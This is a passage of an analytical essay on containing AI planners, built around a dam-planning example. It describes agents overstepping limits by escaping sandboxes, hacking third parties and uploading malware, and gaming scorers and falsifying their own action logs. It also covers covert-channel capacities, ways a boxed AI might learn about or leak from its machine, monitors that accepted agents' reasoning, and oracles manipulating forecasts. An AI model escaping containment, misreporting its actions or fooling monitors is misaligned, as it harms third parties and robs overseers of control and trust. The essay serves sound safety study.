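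### How much a slow leak can carry

If engineers can't close a channel, they can follow Lampson's cheaper suggestion and limit its capacity. The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which a sender can get information through it with as few errors as the sender likes. For a simple noisy channel it is

C = max I(X; Y),

where X is the signal sent, Y is the signal received, and I(X; Y) is the average number of bits that Y reveals about X. The maximum is over all the ways the sender could choose its signals.

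Noise lowers a channel's capacity but doesn't necessarily reduce it to zero. Suppose the planner sends ones and zeros by some faint effect, and a listener outside misreads 45% of them. The listener does barely better than guessing, but the capacity is still about 0.007 bits per signal. At a hundred signals a second, a suitable code can get about 0.7 bits through every second. Lampson made the same point in 1973, writing that a program's effect on the system can be as small as you like and still carry a reliable message, provided it isn't zero.

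Real channels can be about this faint. Buckley and colleagues measured a channel of 9.6 millibits, about a hundredth of a bit, between two programs that shared a copy of the kernel. A program that could use this channel a hundred times a second would send about one bit per second. When each program had its own copy of the kernel, the measurement fell to 0.1 millibits, no more than statistical noise.

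At one bit per second, a planner could send 2,592,000 bits (324 kilobytes) during a 30-day run, which is enough for about 54,000 words of plain English.

The US Defense Department set limits for covert channels in its 1985 criteria for evaluating secure computers, in a chapter called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The table applies those limits to a 30-day run.

| Rate | Total in 30 days | Guidance |
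|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 32.4 megabytes | Anything faster counts as "high", and systems holding classified data should not contain it |
| 1 bit per second | 324 kilobytes | Anything slower is acceptable in most applications |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 32.4 kilobytes | If a channel may be faster than this, the system should be able to audit its use, wherever possible |

A channel just below one bit per second would therefore have been acceptable for most purposes. The department took the figure of 100 from the speed of many computer terminals at the time, and it tolerated slower channels because removing them would have reduced performance too much. That compromise may be sensible when the danger is that somebody copies out a large archive of secrets, but it is less sensible when a very short message could do the damage. If the ministry is choosing between eight valleys, a land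 speculator needs only three bits to learn which one the planner has picked, and such a channel could send them in about three seconds.

Moskowitz and Kang, in *Covert Channels*, argued that a channel's capacity alone is not enough to judge how dangerous it is, and proposed adding a "small message criterion". For example, suppose each bit takes one second longer to send than the last, starting at one second. The channel's long-run rate is zero, but in 30 days it still carries 2,276 bits, enough for a couple of sentences.

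These totals only matter if someone receives the data. In Lampson's story, the program's owner wrote it and is waiting outside with the right decoder. A planner might have no such accomplice, and 324 kilobytes encoded in a varying workload would not help carry out its plan if nobody were watching. The danger is greater if another copy of the system is running elsewhere, or if a person has agreed to listen.

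### Physical traces

Even a computer with no network connection emits electromagnetic radiation, sound and heat. Its power draw also varies, and an observer can time its responses. These effects are side channels when they reveal information that a program isn't trying to send, and covert channels when the program deliberately varies them to communicate.

Buckley and colleagues leave everything except timing out of their analysis, because the other kinds generally require an observer to be close to the machine. Murray and colleagues likewise assume that the machine is physically secure. For the dam planner, this moves part of the problem from software to buildings and staff. Distance and shielding weaken most physical traces, and a ministry that can afford a dam can afford a thick wall. But the machine still needs electricity and cooling, and people have to maintain it. Distance also does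 nothing about the moment at which a message arrives, which anyone who receives the message can observe, however far away they are. (Releasing the plan at a fixed time takes care of that one.)

Engineers can greatly reduce the rate of such leaks, but I know of no argument that they can reduce it to zero while people still use the machine.

 

### Keeping information out

Noninterference can also apply inward, and Goguen and Meseguer call a group isolated only if it has no effect on outsiders and they have none on it. The inward direction may be easier to secure. In 2022 the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) argued that a program can be kept from learning about its surroundings, even though it is so hard to stop information from leaking out.

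The argument turns on a difference between the two sides of the wall. Someone outside a computer can use any physical instrument to study it. A program inside has only its calculation. If the calculation is deterministic, its state at each step follows from the state before:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ).

Everything the program computes is then fixed by F and its starting state s₀. The same calculation gives the same result wherever it runs, so the program can't use the result to determine where it is. In information-theoretic terms, once s₀ is given, later states contain no further information about the outside world.

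A running program can be cut off from the world only if it has no clock, no network and no source of true randomness. If it needs random numbers, it can take them from a fixed list or compute them with a formula. Software for blockchains, the shared ledgers behind digital currencies, already runs under similar rules because thousands of computers have to agree on every result.

Isolation also depends on what people put into the computation. A follow-up post, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, quotes davidad's proposal to supply only inputs that would be just as likely in an alternate universe where octopus-like minds had built the AI and atoms obeyed different laws. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself meets this condition, because it learns nothing about viruses or human psychology however good it gets.

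Critics replied that real processors do not compute mathematical functions perfectly. They have design flaws, they make errors when they get hot, and cosmic rays flip bits in memory. A program that found any such irregularity might be able to use it as a crude clock, and many known weaknesses in processors become exploitable once a program can measure time.

Davidad replied that memory in large computing clusters suffers between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours, and that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took perhaps one to three million device-hours. That gives at most 0.06 expected faults. A run a thousand times larger might have sixty, but an AI could learn nothing useful about life on Earth from a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The follow-up post puts the chance of learning anything through side channels at zero, on the grounds that nobody can learn from pure noise.

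Zero information is too strong a claim, because errors that depend on temperature or on what the program is doing are not pure noise and could reveal something about the machine. Inferring facts about virology from them would be much harder, so davidad's claim about particular facts of biology or psychology looks safe enough. But information about the machine would be more useful to a program trying to get out.

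The AI might learn about the machine even if the hardware works correctly. Computers round off their sums, so the order of addition can change the answer. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. If eight processor cores each add up an eighth of a list, the rounding in the total may show how the work was divided. This is deterministic, and it reveals a little about who built the computer. Davidad thought many such conventions were natural enough that alien engineers would choose them too, which would make them uninformative. Others replied that every small design choice adds a few bits of information.

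Parallel hardware also makes isolation difficult in practice. When thousands of chips work together, the order in which they finish depends on physical details such as temperature and network traffic. If the program adds up results as they arrive, those details affect the rounding and therefore the calculation. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order, but some chips must then wait for others. Davidad accepted that this takes extra work on graphics processors, but expected no noticeable loss of speed compared with good current practice.

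Another advantage of determinism is that operators can test for it by running the planner twice from the same starting state. The two runs should match bit for bit, and any difference means that something outside the computation affected at least one of them. A match is weaker evidence of isolation, since the same flaw could affect both runs in the same way.

### Steering without information

Keeping a system ignorant might also limit what it can do. In 2000 the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a bound on control that holds however clever the controller is. Entropy here measures, in bits, how uncertain the state of something is. If a controller obtains I bits of information about a system, then

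reduction in entropy ≤ best reduction achievable blind + I.

Suppose a sluice wheel is equally likely to be in any of eight positions around a circle, which is three bits of uncertainty. If a controller can't see the wheel, all eight positions remain equally likely however far it turns the wheel. If the controller learns which half of the circle the wheel is in, which is one bit, it can turn the wheel to whichever half it chooses, but two bits of uncertainty remain. It needs all three bits to put the wheel in a specific position.

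Some researchers hope to contain an AI by limiting its information about its surroundings. If getting out requires more of this information than the system has, it can't reliably get out, no matter how intelligent it is. One objection is that a few bits can give access to many more, as when a short password unlocks a long message. Defenders reply that the password helps only if the system can then read the message, and that the box would restrict that too.

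The reply fails if the box already contains the long message. For example, a planner whose library includes manuals for every common type of computer needs only a few more bits of information to work out which manual describes its own machine.

The bound also doesn't rule out actions that need no information. If the sluice wheel has a stop at the closed position, a controller that keeps turning it will close the gate from any starting point. Flooding a valley could be such an action. An escape probably has to be precise, which ignorance makes difficult, but a system with some crude means of affecting the world could do great harm without knowing much about it.

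### What a planner has to be told

A dam planner can't meet the condition on inputs. Its river records, rock samples, building laws and census data describe this planet and the people of one valley, so they would not be just as likely in a universe with different inhabitants. If the planner is built on a language model, it has also been trained on a large share of what humans have written, including much about computers, persuasion and proposals for isolating AI systems. The few bits it might pick up from rounding errors hardly matter by comparison.

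The ministry could still withhold knowledge the job doesn't require. Designing a spillway doesn't require knowing how processors work, and a planner trained only on engineering and hydrology would know less about its own confinement. Developers would have to train such a system specially, and it would probably plan less well than a general one. This approach doesn't help with resettling the towns, because the planner still has to know about people to do that.

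Determinism still prevents a planner from receiving news during its run. If it starts with last year's records, it can't find out whether the government has fallen, whether anyone is watching the machine, or how the price of land in the valley has changed. This protection ends when the ministry returns the draft with comments. The comments are a new input, and the planner can learn from them what its reviewers noticed and, from what they leave out, what they missed. Resetting the planner erases whatever it inferred in the first round, but someone has to give it the comments if the second attempt is to be any better.

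## How well has isolation held in practice?

Proofs and capacity limits describe how well a box could work if people built it to specification, but some real boxes have leaked. In one early case, the leak was from the outside in, and nothing inside the box could have wanted it.

### The evolved radio

The researcher Paul Layzell used a computer to search for an oscillator that worked without the capacitors that normally set the timing. An oscillator is a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. The computer connected ten transistors in different ways on a real circuit board, scored each circuit's output, and bred new circuits from the best ones. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reported that half of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator.

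Some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Layzell had rewarded strong output even if it was only noise, because otherwise the search never got started. The radio signals were also steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to pass for oscillation. Some of the true oscillators depended on the laboratory too, and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell concluded that such a search may exploit any physical characteristic that can affect how a circuit behaves.

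The radio was not an escape, because nobody had tried to shield these circuits. But a search with no understanding of channels still used one that no one in the laboratory had thought of.

Bird and Layzell thought this was practically impossible in a simulation, where the experimenter decides beforehand which influences exist. That slightly favors isolated planning, since a dam design tested against a simulated river can't come to depend on a soldering iron. But *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the story of the radio and concludes that anything that influences the objective becomes part of the environment. If a planner can reach the program that scores its designs, it may manipulate that program instead of improving the dam.

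### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's computers, largely to find out how a test would score them. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the isolation the company intended. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access, and agents on different tasks were not supposed to have any contact. OpenAI allowed agents to connect only to an internal service for installing software packages. That service had internet access so that it could fetch the packages.

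Most of the failures involved this permitted service. Agents used it to leave messages for each other, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet and then the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The dates below come from the same account and from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
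| 8 May | An agent in training, stuck on a task it can't complete offline, tries to get out through the package service. It fails, but leaves a file there. |
| 12–13 May | Another agent leaves a note asking for a missing file. More agents find such notes and add their own. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. |
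| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic brings the service down. Staff repair it and restart the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to their part in the Hugging Face break-in. |

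The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data. Afterwards it locked away the model mainly responsible and paused its largest planned training run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

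OpenAI took 12 days to trace the second escape, and about eight weeks passed between the first internet access and a full response. Staff saw the message board in May and again in June, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know what it meant. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to the early signs. A ministry with a sealed planner would have the same problem if the technician who saw something odd had no authority to stop the run.

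For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer that would grade their assigned tasks. Many of those tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject any flag they had got in the wrong way.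 OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing, and they could have handed in their flags days earlier.

The agents still bear some blame, because they often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part for that reason. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell. METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material and expects that some of those agents' errors remain. Still, the 7% figure is a reason to worry about judging a sealed system by its logs.

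### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the findings. Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's computers. Claude was told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had left the internet connection open. In three incidents, models looked for the flag on the open internet and used basic techniques to break into real organisations.

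One of those organisations, which had the same name as the fictional target, lost credentials and several hundred rows of data. In another incident, Claude uploaded malware to a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed and nobody had known about for about seven months.

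Anthropic's first explanation was that the models had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise. If so, Claude was carrying out a plan meant for a simulated world in the real one, whereas OpenAI's agents had got past a barrier. A dam planner might sensibly open every gate at once in its simulation to see which towns would flood. If a technician had left the program connected to the real gates, even a well-intentioned planner would drown people. An isolated planner can try disastrous things because they have no effect, so it depends on the seal more than a cautious system acting in the open would.

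By September, Anthropic had partly withdrawn that explanation. Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the malicious software, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Researchers reran it from several points midway through the incident and gave it clearer signs that the systems were real. It acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the history were much more likely to recognise a real system. An older model, Opus 4.7, realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. A third model stopped when it understood where it was, but in most reruns it continued.

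Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning together with recklessness. The models held, or at least stated, a false belief about their surroundings that let them continue with the task. A clearer label on the simulation would help a planner that was only confused more than one that explains the label away.

Axios reported that Meta had disclosed a case similar to those at Anthropic and OpenAI. Unauthorised acts online can also occur without a failure of isolation. In an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, the testers had deliberately given Claude internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. METR (2026) said at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

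### Bad engineering or a limit on engineering?

People who work in computer security tend to blame escapes on weak sandboxes. Thomas Ptacek, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), thought that a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped and attacked most networks if someone had given it the right tools. In his view, the escape at OpenAI is surprising only to people who assume that the company's sandboxes are secure.

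There is plenty of evidence for this. OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert in June, and restarted the tests in July without understanding what had happened. The company was not running monitors like its current ones on these tests. It says the current ones would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it improved them with the incident in mind, so this may overstate how well they work. Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

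Others reply that useful agents need connections that no one can fully seal. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Agents' access is also growing. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 it routinely gave Claude that much access, because its developers got more done that way.

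In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) sides with the security people about what has happened so far. He argues that the companies have contained their agents so badly that nobody can tell whether the models or the infrastructure is at fault. As far as he could see, OpenAI had no security team with clear authority to overrule the researchers who ran its training and tests. In September, after the repairs, OpenAI had to pause training again because an agent had contacted an outside chatbot.

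But Green doesn't think that good sandboxes would be enough. He compares a sandbox whose agent has access to information to a prison with impregnable walls and a front gate that is open all day for visitors and packages. The walls force all traffic through the gate, but someone still has to inspect it. There is too much for people to read, so the inspector has to be another model, at least some fraction as intelligent as the one it guards. Green concludes that such a sandbox is "just another version of the alignment problem". Building a trusted guard would require already having solved much of the problem that the sandbox was for.

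The incidents offer some evidence for this worry. METR found that the model it used to read the agents' records often adopted their point of view uncritically. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Other monitors did catch the behaviour, so Green's point doesn't show that guarding is hopeless, but it does mean that people who add a guard have two models to assess.

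Green also worries about agents that obey the wrong people. One OpenAI agent had decided against running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, but changed its mind when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A sealed planner may have the same weakness if an outsider can insert a sentence into the comments its reviewers send back.

The engineers' argument seems stronger for a system that only plans. The claim that agents need live connections is strongest for agents that do things, such as fixing software or answering email. A system that plans dams can work mostly from records loaded beforehand, and if technicians load the software packages too, it doesn't need a service with an internet connection. It is less clear whether a ministry would accept this arrangement. Anthropic widened Claude's access because refusing it had disadvantages, and making a planner wait a week for new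 river data would have disadvantages too.

### From test environments to a sealed planner

None of these systems was sealed as isolated planning requires, with a finished plan as the only intended way out. OpenAI's agents had access to a shared service, and Claude had an open connection. The incidents therefore don't show whether full isolation would hold against a very capable system that was trying to get out. People had also told these models to break into computers, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. A system planning a dam would have much less reason to look for flaws in its environment.

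For the same reasons, they can't supply the missing figure for ℓ, the chance that one run of the planner causes a catastrophe. In Anthropic's first search, six of the 141,006 runs attacked real organisations, or about one in 23,500. In OpenAI's tests, about 700 of some tens of thousands of agents joined the attack, or at least 0.7%. The second rate is more than 150 times the first, and neither was measured on a disconnected machine.

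The OpenAI case shows that repeated runs need not be independent. One agent found a way out and told the others, and hundreds of them used it. Rebuilding the service wiped the messages. But the model behind the July attack had been in training while the earlier message board existed, and its agents soon built another. OpenAI thinks training had rewarded some of this probing. If operators train a planner on its earlier runs, resetting it between drafts doesn't remove what it learned from them.

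Impossible tasks are another danger that could easily remain when a planner is isolated. A ministry might ask for a dam that supplies a million people, displaces nobody and fits last year's budget. If no such dam exists, a persistent planner may look for some other way to get its plan accepted, as OpenAI's agents did with their flags. OpenAI now tries to reward models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. A ministry would need to be willing to accept "there is no such plan" as an answer.

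Isolation can also fail before planning begins, while the planner is being trained. The first escapes at OpenAI happened in May, during training, when the models were using tools and services that their developers thought the models needed in order to learn. If a ministry later seals the finished system in a room with no network, it isolates only the planning. The seal can't undo anything the system sent out during training or any habits it picked up there.

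## Can a planner be designed to have no reason to influence the outside world?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they believed something on its servers would help their scores. A more secure sandbox makes such an attack harder. Another approach is to design a system that would gain nothing by escaping, so it has no reason to look for security flaws.

### A room with one door

The most detailed design of this kind is BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence", which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, set out step by step. BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns which actions bring it the most reward, where the reward is a number that people supply. A very capable program of this kind normally has a reason to take control of the supply. BoMAI's surroundings are meant to remove that reason:

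1. The computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. The room has one door, and no information can leave while the door is closed.
2. The operator starts an episode, and the door locks. BoMAI prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
3. BoMAI chooses its text to maximise its total reward for this episode alone.
4. If someone presses the button for the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns 0. A time limit ends the episode in any case.
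5. Only then can the operator leave and act on what BoMAI wrote.

BoMAI receives every reward it is trying to maximise before its words can affect anything outside, so power in the outside world would come too late to be useful to it. In the dam example, an engineer might spend a day in the room discussing drafts with the planner and rating them, then carry the last one out. The planner would gain nothing by specifying gates that only a system like itself can run, because nobody will operate the gates until long after the episode ends.

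BoMAI also learns from a human mentor, who chooses its outputs in some episodes. It calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the chance of calling on the mentor falls towards zero. They also expect it to do far better than the mentor, but this is speculation.

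### The reward in the memory

The computer stores the operator's rating as a number in its memory. The rewards are therefore "set in silicon", as Cohen and colleagues put it, and people can change them. BoMAI might model its true reward as whatever number the memory holds, even after the door opens. It could then gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later changes the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits BoMAI's experience as well as the intended one.

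Since experience can't decide between the two, the design relies on the weight that BoMAI gives each hypothesis at the start. Each hypothesis is a world model, here a program that predicts the operator's replies and rewards. The program may use unlimited memory between episodes, but only ℓ cells of memory during one. Its starting weight is proportional to

β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1.

With β = 1/2, a model that needs 20 more memory cells starts out about a million times less likely. If a model's rewards depend on outside events, it has to compute those events during the episode, when memory use is penalized. Otherwise, it can wait to compute the rest of the world until the door opens.

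Cohen and his co-authors call a model benign if the rewards in an episode don't depend on anything outside the room that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model of the world. The theorem then states that, as β approaches 0,

P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) → 1.

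In the proof, a heavy enough penalty on memory makes it very likely that BoMAI eventually stops using models larger than the true one. Its models also become accurate with experience. By the assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign would be larger than the true one, so only benign models remain.

There is little evidence for the assumption. The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), reports on ten standard control tasks, from swinging a pendulum to making a simulated robot walk. Successful programs tended to use wider neural networks on tasks with more variables. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't compare a model of a room with a model of the same room plus the world around it. The assumption could also fail because a model only has to be accurate about conversations that actually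 take place. It could save memory by being wrong about all the others, and use that memory to model the outside world.

The theorem also doesn't specify which episode "from some episode onwards" refers to. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems reasonable for a system that starts out ignorant, but a planner built on a language model would know a great deal about the outside world before its first episode.

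Nobody can run BoMAI, because it would have to compare simulations of the entire world. The BoMAI paper expresses the hope that designers of practical systems will be able to borrow its features. Any such system would still need a sealed room, because the argument depends on the system being able to affect the outside world only through the door.

Even a perfect BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers, which need to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people who discover a faulty answer can try again. They suggest using the next episode to ask for the best argument against a proposal, so that operators get better at judging. But if the proposal is for a dam, people may discover the fault only after they have flooded the valley.

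The BoMAI paper treats blackmail as a more serious concern. BoMAI could threaten harm outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat because it doesn't care about the outside world. The paper's answer is that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. This is good advice, but an operator who follows it can't deliver the dam plan either.

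### Answers that nobody reads

BoMAI gets its rewards before anyone outside can act. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a different design, the counterfactual oracle, which gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it.

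Suppose the ministry asks for F, the highest level the river will reach next spring, and the oracle answers with a number o. In most cases the operators switch the oracle off with no reward and then read the answer. But with some small probability q, they hide the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits until spring, measures the river and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rorke call this an erasure, E. The reward is

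R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting the value it really expects. One example is −(F − o)². The expected reward is therefore

q · E[S(F, o) | E].

The formula no longer includes the cases in which people read the answer. An answer that would trick its readers into releasing the oracle gets no reward for doing so, because people read the answer only when the reward is 0. When the answer is erased, nobody sees o, so o can't change F. The oracle does best by answering E[F | E], the river level it expects if nobody reads its answer, and it has to give that same answer when people do read it.

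Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network's errors fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for read ones. It had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody read its forecasts, which may differ from what they are when people do.

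The device also has to work in the erased cases. After an erasure, the ministry must not put the same question to a second oracle, or the first might be predicting a world shaped by the second one's answer. The automatic scorer must not be open to manipulation. *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (SilentCal, 2018) points out that the reward makes only the answer safe and doesn't limit how the oracle arrives at it. If the oracle could use a leak while working, it would have a motive to do so, since changing the river or the scorer's records could raise its reward in an erased case.

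SilentCal would instead build an oracle that is certain its actions have no effects, so that it would see no point in exploiting a leak. SilentCal describes the post as probably wrong and worries, among other things, that the false belief might correct itself, for instance if the AI built a helper that repeats whatever works.

### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle. People always read its answers, but it can choose them only from a list that people have checked beforehand. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". If none of the answers could get the oracle released, any incentive it has to seek release doesn't matter.

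The operators reward each answer separately, once they know how good it was. If the oracle picks from n options and its choice ranks r-th, the reward might be (n − r)/(n − 1). With eight valleys, the best choice earns 1, the third-best 5/7 and the worst 0. Separate rewards matter because a series of harmless answers could add up to a dangerous message. Suppose that any 5-bit message is safe, and that two oracles each supply half of a 10-bit answer. If nobody can check either half until both have arrived, the oracles could together produce a message that gets them released.

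A ministry could have its own engineers draft eight complete plans and let the oracle pick one. It would then build only a dam that people had designed and found acceptable, although it would lose any better design the AI might have produced. It also couldn't compute the reward, since it would never learn how the other seven dams would have turned out. For research grants, Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest funding the recommended project together with a random one and comparing the results, but a ministry can hardly build a second dam at random, and flood another valley, for comparison.

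### Forecasts that make themselves true

A low-bandwidth oracle's answer can also affect the outcome that people score it against. Investors may bid up a share because the oracle named it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts of this kind. In its example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. The table applies the paper's formula for the readers' reaction to five possible forecasts. The penalty is the expected squared error, so lower is better.

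| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The AI could honestly forecast 10%, 60% or 90%, since each becomes accurate once people have read it. But it scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which exaggerates the danger and causes most of it. Scoring rules of this kind favour forecasts that make the world more predictable, whether or not anyone benefits. For example, they could favour a forecast that drives every farmer out of a valley, because the valley's farm income is easiest to predict when nobody farms there.

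Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest. If there are two possible outcomes and designers know a limit on the forecast's influence, they can get as close to honesty as they like, but only with a rule that penalizes errors vastly more at some probabilities than at others. No proper scoring rule can guarantee this with three or more outcomes. However, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) identifies a simple class of rules that deters manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

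The training method may matter more than the rule. Oesterheld and colleagues find that if each training step treats the outcome as fixed and changes only the forecast, training tends to end at an honest forecast. In the bank example, the forecast would settle at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. The AI wouldn't be choosing the bank's fate to improve its score, but the bank's fate would still depend on the starting forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that an oracle return a set covering all the self-fulfilling answers, so that it has nothing to choose. Readers would then at least know that the outcome depended on them.

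### Why a plan is harder to score than a forecast

The counterfactual oracle avoids self-fulfilling forecasts of a river's level because the river rises or falls whether or not anyone reads the answer, but a plan for a dam has no result unless somebody builds the dam. Armstrong and O'Rorke similarly note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment even after the oracle's answer is erased.

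If the ministry had machines build the dam from an unread plan whenever an erasure happened, it would flood a valley without approval, which isolated planning is supposed to prevent. It would also break the argument for the oracle's safety, which depends on o having no effect on F in the erased cases. If machines carry out the plan, o affects F through every detail of the dam. The oracle would then be choosing actions in the real world and being rewarded for their results.

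This difficulty applies to planners in general. If the ministry scores a plan before anyone acts on it, as in BoMAI's room, it rewards the planner for how good the plan looks. Waiting to see how the dam turns out would give the planner a reason to influence the outside world.

One partial fix is to ask only for forecasts and let people do the planning. A counterfactual oracle could predict next year's rainfall or the price of cement, and engineers could use the answers. The ministry could also ask for conditional forecasts, such as how likely a dam is to succeed at each of several sites. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that such questions have a definite correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action. The dam forecasts would not meet this condition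 if a pessimistic forecast led skilled workers to leave the region whichever site the ministry chose.

Even when the condition holds, the ministry will see the result only at the site it picks. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm that shows why this is a problem. Put in terms of the dam, site A has a 50% chance of success and site B has 25%. The ministry will build at the site with the better forecast and score that forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the predictor is honest, the ministry builds at A, and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If the predictor claims that A has only a 20% chance, the ministry builds at B, where the honest forecast of 25% has an expected score of −0.56. The predictor does better by steering the ministry to the worse site, because the outcome there is easier to predict.

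Hudson describes two older remedies. The ministry could choose at random, giving every site some chance, but then it must be willing to build at the worst one. Or it could let the predictor choose the site and reward the predictor according to how much good the dam does. The ministry would then have to write down exactly what it values, and the predictor would have a stake in the result.

Hudson's own remedy is to use two predictors and score each by how much it beats the other. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the ministry to B, because doing so raises both scores equally. If one predictor understates A's chances and the other reports them accurately, a ministry that uses the more favorable forecast for each site still builds at A, and the first predictor's expected score is 0.22 below the second's. In a toy environment, training on this contest removed manipulation that a model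 had already learned, and did so faster than only removing the incentive to manipulate. The main proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. A dam's results also take decades to arrive, so the ministry would probably have to train the predictors on smaller, quicker projects.

### A planner that wants to be switched off

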